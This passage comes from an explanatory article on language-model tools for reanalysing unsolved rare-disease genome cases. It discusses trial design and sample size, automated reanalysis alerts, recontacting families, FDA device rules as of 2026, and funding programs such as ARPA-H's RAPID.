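Brownstein told the OpenAI panel that her team was still building the tool. In August, the Manton Center reported the study on its website but didn't mention the tool. It doesn't seem to have announced a release date, price or test results since.

OpenAI lists four features that would make such a system safer and easier to check:

- **Versioned prompts** record exactly which instructions produced each report.
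- **Reference checks** confirm that each cited paper exists and supports the claim.
- **Audit logs** keep the data the model received and the steps it took.
- **Calibrated uncertainty** would let reviewers read the model's confidence scores as probabilities.

The first three are mostly ordinary software work. Calibration is harder because it needs hundreds of previously unsolved cases that have since been solved.

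### A trial at several hospitals

OpenAI calls for prospective studies at several hospitals to compare the method with standard practice. In a prospective study, researchers set the rules and then follow patients over time, instead of looking back at old cases.

The choice of comparison group matters a great deal. Standard practice at most hospitals is to do nothing unless a doctor asks, and almost any reanalysis would find more than that. A fairer comparison is reanalysis with a conventional program such as Talos, which had a yield of about 5%. One possible design is:

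1. Ten or more hospitals enroll patients whose exome or genome test found no answer.
2. A computer assigns each patient at random to one of two groups, balancing them for type of disease and time since the last analysis.
3. In both groups, specialists review the variants that the conventional program selects. In one group, they also get the language model's report.
4. A separate panel, which doesn't know the patient's group, decides whether each finding meets the Boston study's definition of a diagnosis.
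5. The researchers follow every family for a year, then run the model on the comparison group too, so that nobody misses a possible answer.

The number of patients depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. Suppose ordinary reanalysis diagnoses 5% of patients and the model would raise this to 8%. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting that rise, and accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The usual approximate formula for the size of each group is then:

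n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.05 and p₂ is 0.08, which gives 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) ÷ 0.0009, or about 1,056 patients per group. If one patient in ten drops out, the trial needs to enroll about 2,350 patients. That is more than the Manton Center's backlog, so the center couldn't run this trial alone. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6% would take more than 16,000 patients.

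The trial should also measure what the Boston team did not:

| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Yield | Confirmed diagnoses within a year, with rediscoveries counted separately |
| Time to a candidate | Days from enrollment to the first variant that reviewers send to a laboratory |
| Expert hours | Logged time for preparing data, reviewing reports and discussing cases |
| False positives | Candidates reviewed, and laboratory tests ordered, that lead to no diagnosis |
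| Cost | Staff, computing and tests, per patient and per diagnosis |
| Effect on care | New treatments, heart or cancer screening, tests of relatives, help at school |

A higher yield might not be worth the extra work. With 1,056 patients per group, yields of 5% and 8% would mean about 53 and 84 diagnoses. If the model's reports added an hour of reviewing per patient, the roughly 32 extra diagnoses would each take about 33 extra hours of expert review. A hospital might prefer to spend that time on long-read sequencing. The model could also be worth using without a higher yield if it halved the reviewing time.

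A smaller study could apply both methods to every patient. If the two methods agreed on most of the diagnoses, roughly 430 to 610 patients would be enough to detect the same rise. But each family would get the results of both methods, so the study couldn't show which one led to better care.

### Reanalysis that starts by itself

Brownstein told the panel that rerunning unsolved cases often and cheaply would lead to many more diagnoses. Shringarpure described a more ambitious version, in which each new paper triggers a recheck of the stored cases and a researcher gets an email if something relevant turns up. Beggs expects AI agents to do this regularly in the background.

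For the invented girl with the damaged gene Q, it could work like this:

1. A program checks every night for new papers and ClinVar entries, and in 2024 it finds the paper linking gene Q to seizures.
2. It searches 2,000 stored cases for rare, damaging variants in gene Q and finds three patients.
3. The language model reads the paper and compares the 11 children in it with each of the three. Only the girl fits.
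4. An analyst receives an alert with the paper, the variant and the model's reasoning.
5. Specialists review the finding, a certified laboratory confirms it, and a genetic counselor calls the family.

The conventional search in step 2 keeps the work manageable. If the hospital ran the model on all 2,000 cases every month, and it named two to six variants per case, reviewers would have 4,000 to 12,000 candidates a month. Many would be ones they had already rejected. Others would be new only because a language model's answers vary from run to run. A simple safeguard is to send an alert only when the model cites evidence that appeared after the last review.

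Conventional software has shown that regular checks can produce a manageable amount of work. At the rate of Talos's later monthly runs, 2,000 cases would produce about ten new variants a month for review. If two people each spent an hour on every variant, the reviews would take 20 hours of staff time a month. A language model might reduce that time by rejecting poor matches, or increase it by suggesting links that Talos's rules would never flag.

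Hospitals should repeat the search when a child's medical record changes, as well as when new papers come out, because a new symptom may fit a disease that geneticists described years ago.

### Who does the work, and who calls the family?

An alert is useful only if somebody is responsible for it, so the hospital has to name a person to receive alerts and a deputy to take over when that person leaves. The laboratory may need a new blood sample, since the old one may have run out or come from a research project. Counselors have to explain results to families who may have stopped expecting any.

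Payment is also unresolved. Beggs said insurers have been slow to pay even for sequencing, although it now costs less than $1,000, a fraction of the price of a typical MRI scan. Automatic reanalysis is harder to bill for, because most checks find nothing and there is no appointment. Insurers could pay a small yearly fee for each stored genome. If they paid only for successful reanalyses, hospitals would have to cover the rest. Computing is cheap with a program like Talos, so most of the money would go to staff and laboratory tests.

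Nobody in the United States has a clearly established legal duty to contact a family years after a test. In 2019, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics said that doctors, laboratories and patients share responsibility for recontact. In practice, each may assume another will do it.

The program that runs the reanalysis is best placed to call the family, because it learns of a finding first. It should ask families at the start which findings they want to hear about, and check their contact details every year. It also needs a plan for patients who turn 18, because the result then normally belongs to them and they may never have agreed to the search. If the patient has died, the program has to know which relative to call.

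Some alerts will be about earlier diagnoses that no longer hold. If new evidence shows that the supposed cause of a disease is harmless, the family needs to know, because healthy relatives may have relied on the original diagnosis.

### US rules at the end of 2026

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document issued in January, explains which software is exempt. The FDA still listed it as current in September. To be exempt, software must meet all four of these conditions:

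- It doesn't analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from testing equipment.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and published studies.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing that person's judgment.
- It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation independently.

The Boston method was designed with the aims of the last two conditions in mind, since it gives specialists several candidates and its reasons for each. The work is also not urgent, which helps because the FDA warns that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, is worse when there is little time to think.

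But the method fails the first condition, because the FDA counts both DNA sequences and filtered lists of variants as patterns. Software that judges the clinical relevance of a patient's variants is therefore a device, however well it explains its results. The guidance's examples of software that can be exempt include tools that match a patient's medical information to peer-reviewed papers. A copilot that searched the literature using symptoms alone might be exempt, but adding the variant table would make it a device.

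The guidance isn't legally binding, and classifying software as a device doesn't ban it. Depending on the risk, the maker may need FDA clearance or approval, or the agency may choose not to enforce its requirements. Software that gives recommendations to patients also counts as a device, so a version of the Manton Center's tool for the public would not avoid device regulation.

Different rules apply to the laboratory that confirms a finding. Many genetic tests are laboratory-developed, meaning the same laboratory designs and performs them. In May 2024, the FDA issued a rule to regulate these tests as devices, but a federal court in Texas struck it down on 31 March 2025. The agency removed the rule that September in *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025). By the agency's central estimate, removing it saves about $1.4 billion a year but gives up benefits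 worth $3.7 billion, though the estimates are very uncertain.

The trade magazine CLP reports that the FDA has resumed its earlier policy of generally not enforcing device rules for laboratory-developed tests. A CLIA-certified laboratory can therefore use its own test to confirm a variant that an AI suggested. It is less clear whether the laboratory could treat the language model as part of its test. A company or hospital that supplied the software to others would have a weaker case for treating it that way.

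The rules are similarly unclear for hospitals that build their own AI. In an opinion article described in RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb argues that Congress should write separate rules for models that academic medical centers develop and use. He opposes both regulating these models as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated.

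The FDA hasn't yet decided how to evaluate generative AI, which produces text or other content. In August 2026, it asked for comments on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which doesn't change any policy. It received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, so the Manton Center's tool could be one of the first.

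Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that submitting a file about an underlying model to the FDA would not authorize that model for use in any device. The device's maker would still have to show that its product is safe and effective. This matters especially for a platform-agnostic tool, which can switch models, because switching would be much less convenient if each change required new evidence.

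Clearer FDA guidance may take a while. The agency hopes to publish draft guidance on generative AI by the end of September 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). It also plans to finish its guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime, which it published as a draft in January 2025. If the generative AI guidance takes as long to finalize, the final version won't appear before 2029.

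### Other programs and newer models

ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds ambitious health research, will spend up to $98.5 million over four and a half years on a much larger effort called RAPID. Four teams will gather data on rare diseases and build AI tools to diagnose them sooner. Probably Genetic, the company whose testing program gave Betsy's family a diagnosis, leads one of the teams.

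Up to $35 million of the money goes to the University of North Carolina and Emory University for a shared data resource, according to Global Genes' *ARPA-H Awards $35 Million to UNC, Emory* (2026). The project's lead scientist, Melissa Haendel, wants to develop models from unusually detailed data on about 2,700 patients, then use them in places without rare-disease specialists. But ARPA-H counts more than 10,000 rare diseases, so most can't be represented among those patients. The wider collection of health records and insurance claims will have to fill some of the gaps.

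RAPID will also run competitions in which different AI systems work on the same cases. If the organizers use patients whose diagnoses have never been published, none of the systems could look up the answers. Using shared cases with unpublished answers could help with two weaknesses in the existing research. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon Web Services have promised computing credits, expert advice and engineering help. Some of these companies may also have models in the competitions, so the organizers should not give them access to the test cases.

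Anthropic (2026) has a smaller program, and invited applications for its rare-disease research grants on 20 July. The grants provide up to $50,000 in credits for its Claude models over six months, for either basic research or drug development, according to Clinical Research News' *Anthropic Announces Rare Disease Research Claude Grants* (2026). Credits pay for running a model, but not for the reviewers or laboratory tests needed to turn its suggestion into a diagnosis.

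The same article describes an Australian project closer to the Boston work. The Centre for Population Genomics is building a Claude-based system that drafts variant classifications for experts to review. The Boston team left classification to people. Drafts could save time if the experts check each piece of evidence instead of only approving the conclusion.

OpenAI also has newer models, including GPT-Rosalind, which it says is designed for life sciences work, including studying how a variant changes a protein's structure and function. That might help with findings like the *S1PR1* deletion in the patient with vitiligo. The Boston study didn't test GPT-Rosalind, and OpenAI says the model would need its own evaluation and access controls. The 2015 classification rules treat computer predictions as supporting evidence, the weakest grade, so even an accurate prediction would do little on its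 own to classify a variant.
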